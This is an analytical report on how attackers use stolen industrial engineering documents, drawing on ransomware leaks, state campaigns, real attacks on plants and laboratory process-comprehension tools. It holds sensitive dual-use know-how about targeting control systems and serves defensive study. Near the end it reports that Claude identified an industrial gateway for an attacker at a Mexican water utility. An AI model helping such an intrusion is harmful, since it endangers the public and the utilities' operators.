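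The leaks ranged from passwords to detailed engineering files. One, from a maker of freight and passenger trains, included backups of project files for Siemens controllers, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Ransomware leaks released with sensitive OT information*. Another listed IT, maintenance and operations staff at a hydroelectric plant operator, with their user rights and some of their passwords. A 2.3-gigabyte leak from a large Latin American oil and gas company contained logins, network diagrams, asset tags, equipment makers' details and pictures of operator panels. The train maker's backups may be the most informative of these, though they might have been for the company's own factory or for something it built for a customer.

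The one-in-seven figure applies to a selected group of leaks from industrial organizations, not to ransomware attacks in general or to industrial victims whose files never reached a leak site. Headlines overstated its scope. ITPro's *One in seven ransomware extortion attacks leak critical OT data* is typical, and Dark Reading's *Mandiant* (2022) has a similar headline.

The figure isn't a reliable estimate even for industrial leaks, because the researchers didn't choose the 70 at random. Industrial Cyber calls the selection "semi-random", but choosing leaks partly by their file lists would favor those that looked promising and so raise the share. Mandiant also examined each leak only superficially and expected that a closer search would have found more, which would make the share too low. The published account doesn't include enough detail to tell which effect was larger.

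Even if the 70 leaks had been a random sample, finding plant documents in 10 of them would be consistent with a real share of about 8 to 24 percent, or roughly 100 to 300 of the year's 1,300 industrial leaks. At the low end, ransomware gangs would still have taken plant documents from far more companies in one year than all the state campaigns above are publicly known to have.

The sample also doesn't show how useful the documents were. "Useful OT information" covers both a project file and a list of passwords, which serve different purposes. Mandiant didn't report how many of the 10 leaks contained enough to explain how a process worked, or whether the drawings matched the plant at the time.

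Newer figures are for victims rather than leaked documents. Dragos reports that ransomware affected 3,300 industrial organizations in 2025, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers, and that the number of groups attacking industrial organizations rose from 80 to 119 in a year. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found that most of the ransomware incidents it analyzed from 2025 also involved data theft for extortion, but warned that its cases, mainly from Mandiant's clients, were only a sample. Applying Mandiant's one-in-seven rate to the 3,300 victims would not reliably show how many had plant documents leaked, because not every victim loses data, not every theft ends in a published leak, and the rate comes from a small sample of 2021 leaks.

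It is also impossible to list who now has these documents, because anyone with the Tor browser, free software for reaching hidden websites, can visit the leak sites. Downloading a single leak is simple but may take hours or days, and collecting many is much harder because the files can fill entire hard drives. Mandiant therefore expected most attackers to concentrate on a few organizations. A user of an underground forum reshared the Latin American company's leak a year after the early-2020 reports, advertising it as containing OT information. In the published accounts of its study, Mandiant explained how attackers could use leaked documents but didn't identify an attack that had used documents from a leak site.

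### What followed the thefts

| Actor and period | Material taken | Known later use |
|---|---|---|
| Night Dragon, 2007–2011 | Production-system files, bidding documents, some SCADA data | None reported |
| Intruders in US gas pipeline companies, 2011–2013 | System manuals, remote terminal unit sites, logins and dial-up details | None reported |
| Volt Typhoon, advisory of 2024 | Diagrams and documents on SCADA, relays and switchgear, probably copied out in one case | None reported |
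| VOLTZITE, Dragos report of 2026 | Configuration files and alarm data | Study of what shuts a process down, with no attack reported |
| AZURITE, Dragos report of 2026 | Network diagrams, alarm data, configuration files, process information | None reported |
| Iranian-affiliated group, 2026 | Project files from exposed controllers | Altered programs, disabled alarms and shutdowns, some disruption and financial loss |
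| Ransomware gangs, leaks posted in 2021 | Diagrams, pictures of operator panels, project-file backups, logins | Publication, and resale or resharing of some files |

The right-hand column is biased toward quick and obvious uses, so later use may be more common than it appears. The Iranian-affiliated group disrupted the same controllers it had copied files from, so investigators helping the victims could see both the theft and the use. An attacker who studied a drawing stolen in 2012 and used it years later, after getting in a different way, would leave almost no evidence connecting the theft to its use.

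Many thefts are probably missing from the table. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) estimates that only 30 percent of OT networks have the visibility needed to detect such threats, and that 56 percent of organizations can't see activity below the boundary between their office and industrial networks. Even perfect monitoring of the industrial network would miss a drawing copied from an office file server or a contractor's laptop. Investigators are more likely to hear about a theft when something breaks afterward. If most of the missing thefts led to nothing, the table overstates how often stolen documents get used.

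The table also lists mostly countries in conflict with the United States, because US agencies and companies wrote most of the accounts. Other governments presumably steal plant documents too. Hemsley and Fisher write that Duqu, malware discovered in 2011, gathered information from organizations including makers of industrial control systems. Duqu shares code with Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged controllers at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant.

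## What happened when attackers reached the machinery

Very few of the known document thefts led to an attack that investigators could trace, so little can be learned from them about how much the documents would have helped. Attacks that reached machinery offer another way to judge this. If an attacker got in but failed because he didn't understand the plant, a better reading of stolen files might have changed the result.

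Four things could limit what attackers do. They may lack access to the machines that control the process. They may lack plant knowledge, which Green and colleagues call process comprehension. They may fail at attack engineering, which means building and testing an attack that has the planned effect on real equipment. Or they may have done all they intended to do.

Stolen documents mainly supply knowledge of a particular plant, rather than general engineering knowledge. Any refrigeration engineer knows that liquid ruins a compressor built for gas, but only someone with a site's files, or access to its staff or controllers, knows how its compressors connect to the rest of the plant.

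### Destroyed compressors and spoiled food

In May 2026, refrigeration engineers went to a food-production plant in Israel where the cold rooms and freezers were getting warmer. The engineers, who had expected a mechanical fault, found that an intruder had reprogrammed the controllers and locked them out of the central one by changing its login. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* gives the fullest account of the damage, based on the findings of Profero, the security company that handled the response. Profero attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a persona that the Iranian state directs.

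The plant ran two carbon dioxide refrigeration systems. The intruder only changed settings on the older one, and the engineers restored it the same night. The attack on the newer one destroyed three compressors and vented the carbon dioxide into the air. The intruder also erased its controller's configuration. The owner needed the electrical schematic for the repair, because the engineers had to rebuild the configuration by tracing every wire in the electrical panel against the schematic, which took days. They then had to install compressors that differed from the originals and rework much of the system.

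*APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026*, a quarterly review by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the Russian company's industrial security team, treats the damage to the two systems as separate cases. It credits the attackers with "considerable understanding" of how modern industrial refrigeration works and where its safety functions are vulnerable. Kaspersky also relied on Profero, so all of this comes from one company's investigation.

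There is fairly good evidence that the attacker knew refrigeration engineering. The combination of changes that Profero found looks deliberate, although someone could in principle have wrecked the compressors by changing settings at random. There is much less evidence that he used plant documents. Neither account mentions stolen drawings or project files, and he may not have needed any, because the newer controller's configuration already linked its inputs and outputs to particular sensors and machines.

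A few months later, attackers caused heavy losses with a much simpler attack on supermarket refrigeration. In October 2026 they warmed the fridges and freezers of hundreds of French shops, and the Paris prosecutor's office reported around 700 victims, according to Eastern Eye's *European supermarkets hit by second wave of freezer cyberattacks after France incident*. A second wave on November 2 affected more than 40 stores in seven countries, according to ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that the spoiled food cost millions of euros and that experts saw no evidence of AI.

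The attackers didn't need engineering drawings to know that food spoils when a freezer warms up. They did need access, which was easy to get. Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026) attributes this to controls that shops had left open to the internet, many of them too old to receive security updates. The same method could work at one shop after another because many used equipment from the same few manufacturers. Investigators haven't identified the attackers or their motive, so it is unclear whether the attackers wanted to do anything worse.

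Engineering knowledge seems to have made the difference between spoiling the stock and destroying the machines. But the cruder attack had far more victims.

### Working from the operators' own screens

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut the power at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, in what Hemsley and Fisher call the first known successful cyberattack on a country's power grid. Roughly 225,000 customers lost power for up to several hours. (Hemsley and Fisher's timeline lists that number under the second Ukrainian attack, in 2016, but it is the usual figure for the first.)

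The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for months. They started in the office networks, collected staff logins and used them to reach the control systems through the companies' remote-access connections. When they acted, they worked largely from the operators' own screens. A distribution company's screens show which breakers supply which lines, so the attackers could cause an outage without first working out the grid's layout from drawings.

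The attackers may still have needed plant knowledge. The three companies had different control systems, and the attackers had months to watch how staff used them. They also prepared software that disabled some of the equipment operators would have used to restore power remotely, so the companies had to send people to substations to restore it by hand. Investigators could reconstruct how the attackers extended their access, but not how long they spent studying what they found. The time needed to gain access is therefore the best-documented limit on how soon they could act, though it may not have been the only one.

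The damage may have been limited because the attackers didn't intend to do more. Power was back within hours, and no public evidence shows whether they tried to damage the grid's heavy equipment and failed or never meant to.

The attack on Muleshoe, a small town in Texas, apparently took much less preparation. In January 2024 intruders reached the operator screen of the town's water system, and a storage tank overflowed for less than an hour before staff took over manually. Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, a group of politically motivated hackers, claimed responsibility and posted a video of the screen.

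This group and its allies usually look for operator screens that anyone can reach over the internet, often with a weak password or none, according to a joint advisory by the FBI, CISA and NSA. They change whatever they can and record the result for social media. They research the company only after breaking in, and they frequently misidentify it. In Assante and Lee's kill chain, the research comes before the break-in.

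According to the agencies, the groups have "limited capabilities, frequently misunderstanding the processes they aim to disrupt". Their attacks most often leave staff temporarily unable to monitor the process and force them to run it by hand. But the agencies also report that the groups have deliberately caused physical damage in some cases. The attackers' ignorance only partly protects a plant, because someone who can't tell a harmless change from a dangerous one may make a dangerous one by accident.

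At Muleshoe, access was easy. The attackers probably knew little about the plant, and they did not need to know much, since an overflowing tank was enough to get attention. The agencies say these groups mainly want notoriety. But they also think Russian military intelligence probably helped set up Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, so its backers may have had other aims.

A plant's physical design can also limit the harm. In the summer of 2026, hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant, and only the water tower saved the town, according to Stengle and Tucker's *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (2026). By August 12, the US government still hadn't officially said who it thought was behind the latest attacks on water systems, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), so there is little evidence of what those attackers knew or wanted.

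### Two failures of attack engineering

Investigators found the Triton malware at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. It targeted the safety controllers, separate computers that stop a process when it becomes dangerous. The tampering twice caused the safety system to shut the plant down. These are the two emergency shutdowns that the Department of Justice described in 2022. The second led to the investigation that exposed the intruders.

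Most analysts think the shutdowns were accidents. The intruders already had deep access and could have stopped the plant by simpler means, and stopping it exposed them. A commentator quoted in Security Magazine said the aim of an attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, almost certainly this one, was to "trigger an explosion". That is plausible given the target, but it remains an inference, because the public accounts describe malware for tampering with the safety system and not the further step that would have caused an explosion.

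The evidence most clearly suggests that attack engineering was what limited the intruders. They knew that make of safety controller extremely well, but their software affected the live controllers in a way they apparently hadn't expected. More testing on matching equipment might have prevented that, but more of the plant's documents probably would not have.

ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants in Israel, failed at a much more basic level. Researchers at the British security company Darktrace analyzed it. The first known sample dates from June 29, 2025, five days after that month's war between Iran and Israel ended, according to The Hacker News (2026). The developers at least claimed to want mass harm. SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* quotes hidden text from the malware that begins "Poisoning the population of".

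ZionSiphon first checks whether it is on an Israeli network. Darktrace found a coding error that makes this check fail even in Israel, and the malware then deletes itself. A single test on a suitable machine would probably have revealed the error.

Correcting that error wouldn't have been enough, because the part of the malware meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure was unfinished. The malware looked for equipment using three industrial communication protocols, but its code for one only partly worked and its code for the other two was incomplete. Kaspersky ICS CERT called it a crude version that wasn't ready for use and attributed this to the developers' "extreme carelessness and immaturity".

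The developers did know something about desalination. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* found a "structured conceptual model" of water treatment in the malware, along with references to major Israeli plants and a large vocabulary for the stages of the process. Much of this industry knowledge could have come from public sources, and it doesn't show that the developers had the tags or project files of any one plant. They may well have lacked plant knowledge too, but the software would have failed before that mattered. The report's title also raises the possibility of a psychological operation, in which case the developers may never have needed the malware to work.

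Hemsley and Fisher describe a similar but far more successful check in Stuxnet, which shut itself down unless it found an exact combination of software and equipment. Some people believe Stuxnet damaged as many as a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Its developers could hardly have written such a check without detailed knowledge of the target plant, so site-specific knowledge was almost certainly essential to the attack. The evidence that such knowledge was essential is less clear for all five attacks in the table below.

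| Attack | Access | Plant knowledge | Attack engineering | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli food producer, 2026 | Not a limit in the end | Enough to do damage, with no sign of stolen documents | No evident difficulty | Probably to destroy equipment |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Best-documented limit, taking months | Operator screens supplied much of it | Worked as planned | An outage, with no clear sign of wanting more |
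| Triton, 2017 | Not a limit | Unclear | **Main limit** | Probably physical damage |
| Muleshoe, 2024 | Easy | Little, and little needed | Little needed | Publicity, which probably limited the damage |
| ZionSiphon, 2025 | Unclear | General knowledge of desalination | **Main limit** | Mass harm, if the hidden text is sincere |

### Is know-how the scarce ingredient?

Kaspersky ICS CERT's review calls many recent attempts to interfere with industrial systems "either timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* draws on the same review to argue that attackers mainly lack knowledge of the machinery, and that this knowledge accounts for the whole difference between the destruction of compressors in Israel and the failure of ZionSiphon.

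The theory works better in a narrower form, in which engineering knowledge matters a lot to an attacker who wants to break a machine and much less to one who is content to interrupt a service or spoil food. The comparison itself doesn't hold up. At Muleshoe and the supermarkets, attackers did real harm while apparently knowing very little. Triton's developers had plenty of expertise and still gave themselves away. ZionSiphon would have deleted itself even if its developers had known desalination plants well.

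Kaspersky's judgment holds up better, partly because clumsiness covers bad software as well as ignorance of the plant. But Kaspersky ICS CERT's other report on the quarter, *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), suggests that the victims' defenses mattered at least as much as the attackers' skill. It counts 163 victim-confirmed incidents and describes five cases of attacks on control systems, some from 2025. It concludes that the organizations that suffered most were those that had given too little attention to the security of their automation.

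The individual cases mostly fit that conclusion. A student in Taiwan halted four trains for 48 minutes through a radio system whose settings apparently hadn't changed in 19 years. At US gas stations, hackers falsified the readings of fuel-tank gauges that had no password. At a Swedish power plant, built-in protection defeated the attack. In all three cases, the outcome seems to have depended little on how well the attacker understood the process.

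The most impressive attacks are also an unreliable guide to how much know-how matters, because attackers with deep knowledge usually have other advantages. Kaspersky's quarterly review also covers fast16, malware from 2005 that corrupted engineering simulations, including those of nuclear explosions. Its developers clearly knew a great deal of physics. They presumably also had money, time and somewhere to test, as Stuxnet's developers did, and it is hard to tell which of these was decisive.

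The case of Vitek Boden, a lone insider, comes a little closer to separating the role of knowledge from that of access, but doesn't fully do so. In 2000, without state support, he caused the release of more than 265,000 gallons of untreated sewage in Maroochy Shire, Australia, in revenge for not getting a job with the council. He had worked for the company that installed the control system, and Hemsley and Fisher report that police found specialized SCADA equipment in his car.

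Kaspersky expects AI tools to make up for attackers' lack of expertise soon. Help Net Security sees an early sign of this in the intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where Anthropic's AI model Claude picked out an industrial gateway for the attacker. If they are right, much of the help may not depend on stolen documents. Someone without drawings could use an AI model to learn refrigeration engineering, and an AI coding tool might well have caught the error in ZionSiphon. Reading stolen documents faster would probably help most with a highly specific attack like Stuxnet.

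### The attempts nobody hears about

Five attacks, spread over more than ten years and four industries, are too few to support a general rule. They also aren't a random sample. The public knows about them because something visibly went wrong or because researchers happened to find the malware.

The public record includes almost no attackers who gave up. An intruder who stole a plant's drawings, couldn't make sense of them and moved on would leave evidence of a theft at most. The record therefore probably understates how often a lack of plant knowledge stopped someone. It must also miss many attacks that failed in development, since developers who can't get a tool to work usually keep that to themselves.

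Even successful attacks can take months to come to light. On December 29, 2025, attackers shut down a steam turbine at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, left the case out of *Energy Sector Incident Report*, its first report on that day's attacks, because the analysis took more than three months, according to its *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. *Energy Sector Incident Report* noted that publicly reported attacks rarely affect both office systems and physical equipment. Nearly ten months passed between the first known sample of ZionSiphon and the press coverage of Darktrace's analysis.

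None of the five attacks is a clear example of an attacker who had access and working tools but failed because he couldn't understand the plant. Such a case would be the best evidence that reading documents faster could make attacks more dangerous. It is also among the least likely to become public, because the plant would keep running and nobody would have much reason to investigate.

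## Laboratory experiments on understanding a plant from its files

Reports of real attacks rarely show how an intruder works out how a plant runs from its files, but researchers can attempt this step in a laboratory. The best-known attempt is a 2017 study by Green and colleagues, which introduced the term "process comprehension". They concluded that an attacker without detailed knowledge of a plant is unlikely to achieve more than disruption that staff would detect at once. Researchers have also built three tools that automate part of the work, one before 2017 and two since. None of the tools uses a language model, and their developers tested them on small systems, single controllers or simulations.

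### A water system with two tanks

Green and colleagues worked on a small water system with two tanks. A Siemens controller ran the pumps and valves, and a touch-screen panel showed the process to local operators. A separate Schneider unit sent data to a remote monitoring station, and a data historian stored the long-term records. The researchers chose the kind of equipment that real utilities use, but kept the system small so that readers could follow the argument.

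The study's task was to make the second tank overflow without the operators noticing. Much of the difficulty comes from the secrecy, because an intruder would have to understand the pumps and valves and also know every place where the rising water would show up, and what a normal reading looks like there. The study doesn't cover how an intruder would get into the network, so it is mostly about what he would have to know once he was inside.

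The researchers examined six kinds of source: the controller program, the operator screen's configuration, the historian's configuration, network traffic, the P&ID with its related drawings, and written material such as procedures and equipment specifications. For the first three, they compared different copies of the same information, because an intruder might find it on an engineer's computer or on the device itself.

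The choice of copy mattered most for the controller program, because only the engineer's copy had the comments that linked a line of logic to "Valve 2". The data points in that copy had no readable tags, so the comments were the only link to the valve.

The version of the operator screen's configuration stored on the device also lacked much of the original information, but it kept the graphics, which anyone could view by running the compiled file in the vendor's software. Some network details were readable in the raw file.

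The copies hardly differed for the data historian. Its configuration file showed readable names beside the data points even in a plain text editor, so an intruder could look up names missing from the controller program without special software.

Network traffic showed which devices exchanged data while the process was running, how often, and with what values. But the traffic only becomes a useful record of the plant's behavior once the reader has used the other sources to match the data points to equipment.

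### Four questions about the same plant

The table lists four questions that anyone trying to understand the two-tank system would have to answer, and the sources that help answer each.

| Question | Sources that help to answer it | Why one source isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| What connects to what? | P&ID for tanks, pipes, pumps and valves; wiring diagram for the links to controllers; device configurations and network traffic for the links between devices | The P&ID doesn't contain the control logic, and the traffic doesn't show the pipes |
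| What do the sensors measure? | P&ID for the sensors themselves; operator-screen and historian configurations for names; operator-screen configuration for scaling; network traffic for live values | One level sensor bypasses the main controller, so the controller program doesn't cover it |
| What safeguards exist? | Controller program for rules in software; P&ID for mechanical protection; electrical drawings for interlocks; equipment specifications for physical limits | The controller program leaves out the check valves, and the P&ID leaves out the software rules |
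| What would operators see? | Operator-screen configuration for the local display; P&ID and the remote unit's configuration for remote monitoring; historian configuration for what goes on record; network traffic for normal values | The local display doesn't show what the remote station receives |

The sensor that bypasses the main controller is the best argument for consulting several sources. It sits on the first tank and reports directly to the remote monitoring unit. The second tank fills from the first, so the sensor's reading would give a remote operator a good idea of what was happening in both. An intruder who had read only the controller program, even a perfectly commented copy, wouldn't know about the sensor, which appears on the P&ID.

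According to Green and colleagues, such arrangements are common in real plants. Sometimes engineers want a backup, and sometimes they add a second sensor because one device couldn't get the reading from another. Fixes like these make every site a little different from its standard design, and someone relying on general knowledge of water systems would miss them.

Answering the question about safeguards draws on the widest range of material. Some of it is public. For example, a manufacturer may publish how long a pump can run dry before it is damaged. But that specification is useful only to a reader who knows which pump the plant has, and the reader would probably learn that from the plant's own files.

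The four questions also differ in the consequences of a wrong answer. An attacker who misunderstood the connections would probably fail to move the water, while one who misunderstood what the operators could see might move it but be caught. Much of the work in the 2017 study went into avoiding detection, so its conclusions may apply less to attackers who don't mind being caught.

### What the testbed leaves open

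The researchers knew the testbed, so they knew which files existed, which ones mattered and roughly what they contained. An outsider would have to discover all that, and might spend days on an irrelevant drawing. The study is therefore good evidence of where each piece of information is kept, but weak evidence of how hard it would be for an outsider to put the pieces together.

The system's small size also made the task easier. The controller used only one continuously varying measurement, so that input had to be the water level. In a plant with hundreds of sensors, identifying the right input could be a large part of the work. The files also matched the actual system, so the researchers never had to choose between conflicting drawings.

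In other ways the study may make the attacker's job look harder than it is. It showed that no single source gives a complete picture of the plant and that the six sources fill one another's gaps, but the exercise wasn't repeated with some of them missing. The study therefore doesn't establish that an attacker needs a complete picture. Two or three sources might have been enough to flood the tank, or even to hide the flood.

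They also didn't time the tasks or ask anyone else to try them. Their ranking of the slowest tasks is therefore the informed opinion of three specialists, and it can't show how many days an attacker would save if software did the reading.

### SABOT and the problem of unnamed data points

Five years earlier, McLaughlin and McDaniel had tried in *SABOT* (2012) to automate matching a controller's data points to physical equipment. The popular opinion at the time, according to McLaughlin's *On Dynamic Malware Payloads Aimed at Programmable Logic Controllers*, was that automated attacks on controllers weren't practical without prior knowledge of the physical process.

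SABOT tested the narrower question of whether software could use the control program to work out which data point in the controller belongs to which valve or motor. It assumed that the attacker already understood how the plant behaves. McLaughlin and McDaniel thought that in most cases the only other way to find out was to go to the plant and read the labels on the wires. A stolen wiring diagram could supply much of the same information, so SABOT in effect replaces a document the attacker lacks.

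The user gives the tool a formal description of the plant's behavior, for example that pressing the start button opens a certain valve. The tool then searches the control program for data points that behave as the description requires.

The researchers tested it on five small systems: a container-filling line, a motor, a set of traffic lights, a tank that neutralizes acidic liquid, and a railway junction. They also added features that the descriptions didn't mention, such as an emergency stop button, a panel of indicator lights, or a second copy of the whole process. Some combinations didn't apply, which left 22 tests.

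When the description covered everything in the system, the tool identified every device correctly in all five systems. It got three of the five completely right in every variant. But in the traffic lights and the neutralization tank, a single unexpected emergency stop button was enough to keep it from identifying any device. The button made general statements about the plant false, because there was now always a situation in which a valve that should open would stay shut.

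McLaughlin and McDaniel then loosened the descriptions to allow for a possible emergency stop, and had the tool separate processes that ran independently. The tool then got four of the five systems right in every variant. The "4 out of 5" in the paper's summary refers to this result and is somewhat generous, because the researchers made the changes after seeing what had gone wrong and tested them on the same systems. The tool still made errors on the neutralization tank. With a second tank in series, for instance, it confused devices in one tank with their counterparts in the other.

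The tool finished 17 of the 22 original tests in less than ten seconds each, and the slowest took 1 minute 44 seconds. When the researchers combined all five systems into one program, no search took longer than 76 seconds, and the tool made one wrong match, mistaking part of the railway junction for the motor. A colleague who hadn't worked on the earlier analysis wrote a second, quite different program for the traffic lights, and the results were identical.

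These times don't include writing the description, the step for which the attacker would need to understand the plant. McLaughlin and McDaniel wrote that SABOT is "not for adversaries that do not understand the behavior of the victim plant". They thought an attacker could get that understanding from machinery in plain view, equipment data sheets, operator screens or a junior employee. That seems realistic for traffic lights, but less so for a chemical process inside closed vessels.

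The experiments had other limitations. The tool handled only on/off signals and timers, but most of the important measurements in a water or chemical plant vary continuously. The researchers also wrote the descriptions and the programs from the same accounts of each process, whereas an attacker working from a ten-year-old operating procedure might describe a plant that has since changed. They argued that their test programs were at least as complex as the one Stuxnet attacked, but that comparison leaves out whatever Stuxnet's developers had to learn about centrifuges.

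The approach also depends on turning a compiled control program back into logic that software can analyze. SABOT's developers did this for one standard instruction format. Six years later, Keliris and Maniatakos (2018) still called automating this an open problem, mainly because manufacturers use proprietary compilers. They proposed a method and noted that it could also speed up investigations after an attack.

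### Learning from the controller alone

Some of the 2017 study's team, including Marina Krotofil, also worked on the next tool. In *PCaaD* (short for "process comprehension at a distance"), Green, Knowles and colleagues (2021) asked how much an intruder could learn from a controller without any of the plant's documents and without drawing attention. They reported a consensus among researchers and practitioners that this was impractical.

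They took advantage of engineers' habit of copying ready-made program blocks from manufacturers' libraries into their own programs. These blocks do common jobs, such as counting items, regulating a temperature or sending an alert, and the same block is laid out the same way in a waterworks and a power station. Someone who has studied the manufacturer's library can therefore recognize a block in an unfamiliar controller, even when the controller's copy of the program has no comments, and can tell what the values stored in that block mean.

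The team demonstrated the idea on a Siemens 300-series controller, chosen because it was widely used. To identify library blocks, they sent the same kind of request that an operator screen routinely sends. They also read some of the stored settings and showed that an intruder could change some of them. Further tests suggested that the approach would also work on several related Siemens models, and the team found similar weaknesses in blocks that another manufacturer, ABB, supplied for Siemens controllers.

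They reported no success rates or times and didn't try the method on programs from working plants, so it is hard to say how much of a typical program an intruder could recognize. They cited a study of two car factories in which engineers used library blocks repeatedly, but a specialized chemical plant might have far more custom code.

The method also yields limited information about a plant. A counter block shows that the controller is counting something and what the current total is, but not whether the total refers to liters of treated water or jars on a conveyor. The team's detailed examples involved communication settings, email alerts and a counter, which reveal little about a physical process. Other blocks in the library are more informative, since one monitors safety doors and several regulate control loops. But recognizing a block that regulates something does not identify the tank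 or furnace it regulates.

In their 2021 paper, Green and colleagues acknowledged that the method "does not provide full process comprehension" and recommended treating it as an addition to existing ways of studying a plant.

Blocks a company has written for itself are a particular problem for the method, because an intruder has no earlier copy to compare them with. He could get one by stealing source code from the plant or from the contractor who programs its controllers. If a contractor uses the same blocks in several clients' controllers, project files stolen from that contractor might help an intruder read the code in all of them.

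Siemens responded that the memory layout in these controllers was a design decision from the 1990s that it couldn't easily change without breaking existing installations. It recommended restricting network access and said its newer controllers had additional protection. The researchers believed an intruder could get around some of the newer features, but left that for future work. Siemens had committed to selling the 300 series until 2023 and supporting it for ten more years, so many of these controllers will probably stay in service into the 2030s.

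### One diagram and one attempt

Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues (2022) challenged the 2017 study most directly in *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*. They reviewed earlier research and found that others studying attacks had used several kinds of plant data. They asked whether an attacker could manage with only an abstract diagram of which sensors, set points and actuators belong to which control loops.

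Their attacker wants to shut a plant down quickly by falsifying one sensor's readings. He gets only one attempt, because the operators would investigate afterward, and he can't rehearse on a simulation. The researchers tested whether the diagram helps him choose the right sensor. They counted a choice as a success if it was one of the three that would shut the plant down fastest. They searched the diagrams for structures that resemble known weaknesses in ordinary software, using no information about temperatures, pressures or chemistry.

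The test plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that two engineers published in 1993 and that security researchers often use. It has 41 sensors and 12 actuators, and its inventors left the control system for others to design. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues used two published designs, one with 16 sensors and one with 10. They ran 748 simulations, some with disturbances such as sticking valves, that together represented about two and a half years of operation.

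They compared their method with choosing a sensor at random.

| Control design | Basis for the false reading | Chance of picking one of the three fastest, diagram / random | Average hours to shutdown, diagram / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 16 sensors | No past data | 100% / 19% | 0.2 / 2.7 |
| First, 16 sensors | Lowest past reading | 100% / 19% | 1.2 / 24.2 |
| First, 16 sensors | Highest past reading | 100% / 19% | 1.1 / 24.9 |
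| Second, 10 sensors | No past data | 67% / 30% | 0.5 / 1.6 |
| Second, 10 sensors | Lowest past reading | 33% / 30% | 4.4 / 20.8 |
| Second, 10 sensors | Highest past reading | 67% / 30% | 2.0 / 26.0 |

(The random averages leave out sensors that never caused a shutdown. They also count a run that lasted the full 72 hours as 72, so the true gap is probably larger.)

On the first design, the method selected a single sensor, which was the second or third fastest every time. Krotofil and Cárdenas, working earlier with a full simulation of the same plant, had put that sensor among their three best targets, so the diagram led to much the same answer as a far more detailed model.

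The method did less well on the second design. It narrowed ten sensors down to three, but in one set of tests only one of those three was among the fastest, which is hardly better than chance. However, it reliably avoided the sensors that had no effect, so it reached a shutdown much sooner on average.

Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues concluded that "the difficulty of preparing ICS attacks is lower than previously thought". Their results support that for this kind of attack, but choosing a sensor at random is a weak baseline. A chemical engineer with the same diagram would have been a better comparison, since the engineer might well have picked a good sensor from experience.

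The simulated plant was also fairly easy to shut down. In the tests without past data, an attacker could eventually cause a shutdown by falsifying almost any sensor in the first design, or any of seven of the ten in the second. In those tests, the diagram mostly helped the attacker cause a shutdown sooner. That could still matter a great deal, since operators have far less chance to react in 12 minutes than in several hours.

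The study also assumes that the attacker can already alter any sensor reading, which means that he has access and knows which data point belongs to which sensor on the diagram. The researchers treated the method of altering the readings as outside their scope.

They also assumed that the diagram was accurate. Its labels match the variable names in the simulation's code, so they evidently worked from the exact control design. They suggested that software could extract such a diagram from a P&ID, but they didn't try it with a real drawing and said only that a P&ID "might" contain the necessary information about control loops.

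At some sites, an intruder might not need a drawing. At the University of Twente, researchers reconstructed a diagram of the building controls by listening to network traffic. In seven weeks they mapped 4,771 elements in more than 20 buildings. This worked because the buildings used BACnet, a communication standard whose messages describe how sensors, set points and actuators belong together. Many industrial networks don't carry such descriptions, and a refinery is very different from a campus heating system.

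### What remains of the 2017 claim

Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues presented their 2022 work as a challenge to the view that attackers need detailed knowledge, citing the 2017 study by Green and colleagues as an example of that view. But Green and colleagues wanted to cause a specific physical effect and hide it from the operators, whereas the 2022 attack ends with an emergency shutdown that everyone in the control room would notice. Green's team had never denied that an attacker with little knowledge could cause that sort of disruption.

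The 2022 results weaken the broader claim that nobody can choose an effective target in a complicated plant without combining many documents. One good diagram was enough to find a sensor that could be used to stop a simulated chemical plant within minutes, so an attacker who would settle for a shutdown has less need for a large collection of stolen files.

A diagram without temperatures, pressures or limits is much less useful to an attacker who wants the plant to keep running badly. In her thesis, Krotofil divides an attack on a physical process into five stages: access, discovery, control, damage and cleanup. Her example is a plan to cause lasting economic damage at a simulated vinyl acetate plant. An emergency shutdown would presumably ruin this plan by alerting the staff and ending the losses the attacker wanted to prolong. The attacker would need to know how far he could push the process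 without triggering its protection, which such a diagram doesn't show.

Work on SABOT and PCaaD suggests that missing comments protect a plant less than the 2017 example implies, especially if its programs are simple or consist largely of standard blocks. SABOT can attach meanings to the data points in a simple program if the user already understands the plant, and the 2017 paper cites it as a way to match a controller's variables to the physical world. PCaaD can recognize the parts of a program that came from a manufacturer's library.

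However, none of the teams went from an unfamiliar plant's files to a planned physical effect. SABOT's users have to supply an understanding of the process. The attacker in the 2022 study must already know which data point belongs to which sensor. PCaaD identifies standard blocks but not the equipment they control. In principle, one method could fill a gap left by another, but errors would carry over from one to the next, and none of the teams measured how quickly they would add up. All the teams worked with accurate information, so the experiments don't show what happens when a drawing is out of date.

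The 2017 paper also argued that an attacker would have to repeat the work at each facility, but the evidence for this is mixed. PCaaD offers some knowledge that carries over between facilities, because a library block means the same thing wherever an engineer has used it. The 2022 simulations support the paper's argument. Both control designs ran the same chemical plant, with the same vessels and reactions. Yet in the tests without past data, the sensor that stopped the plant fastest under the second design was one of the slowest under the first, so an attacker who relied on what worked under the second design would have chosen badly under the first.

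## How well AI reads engineering documents

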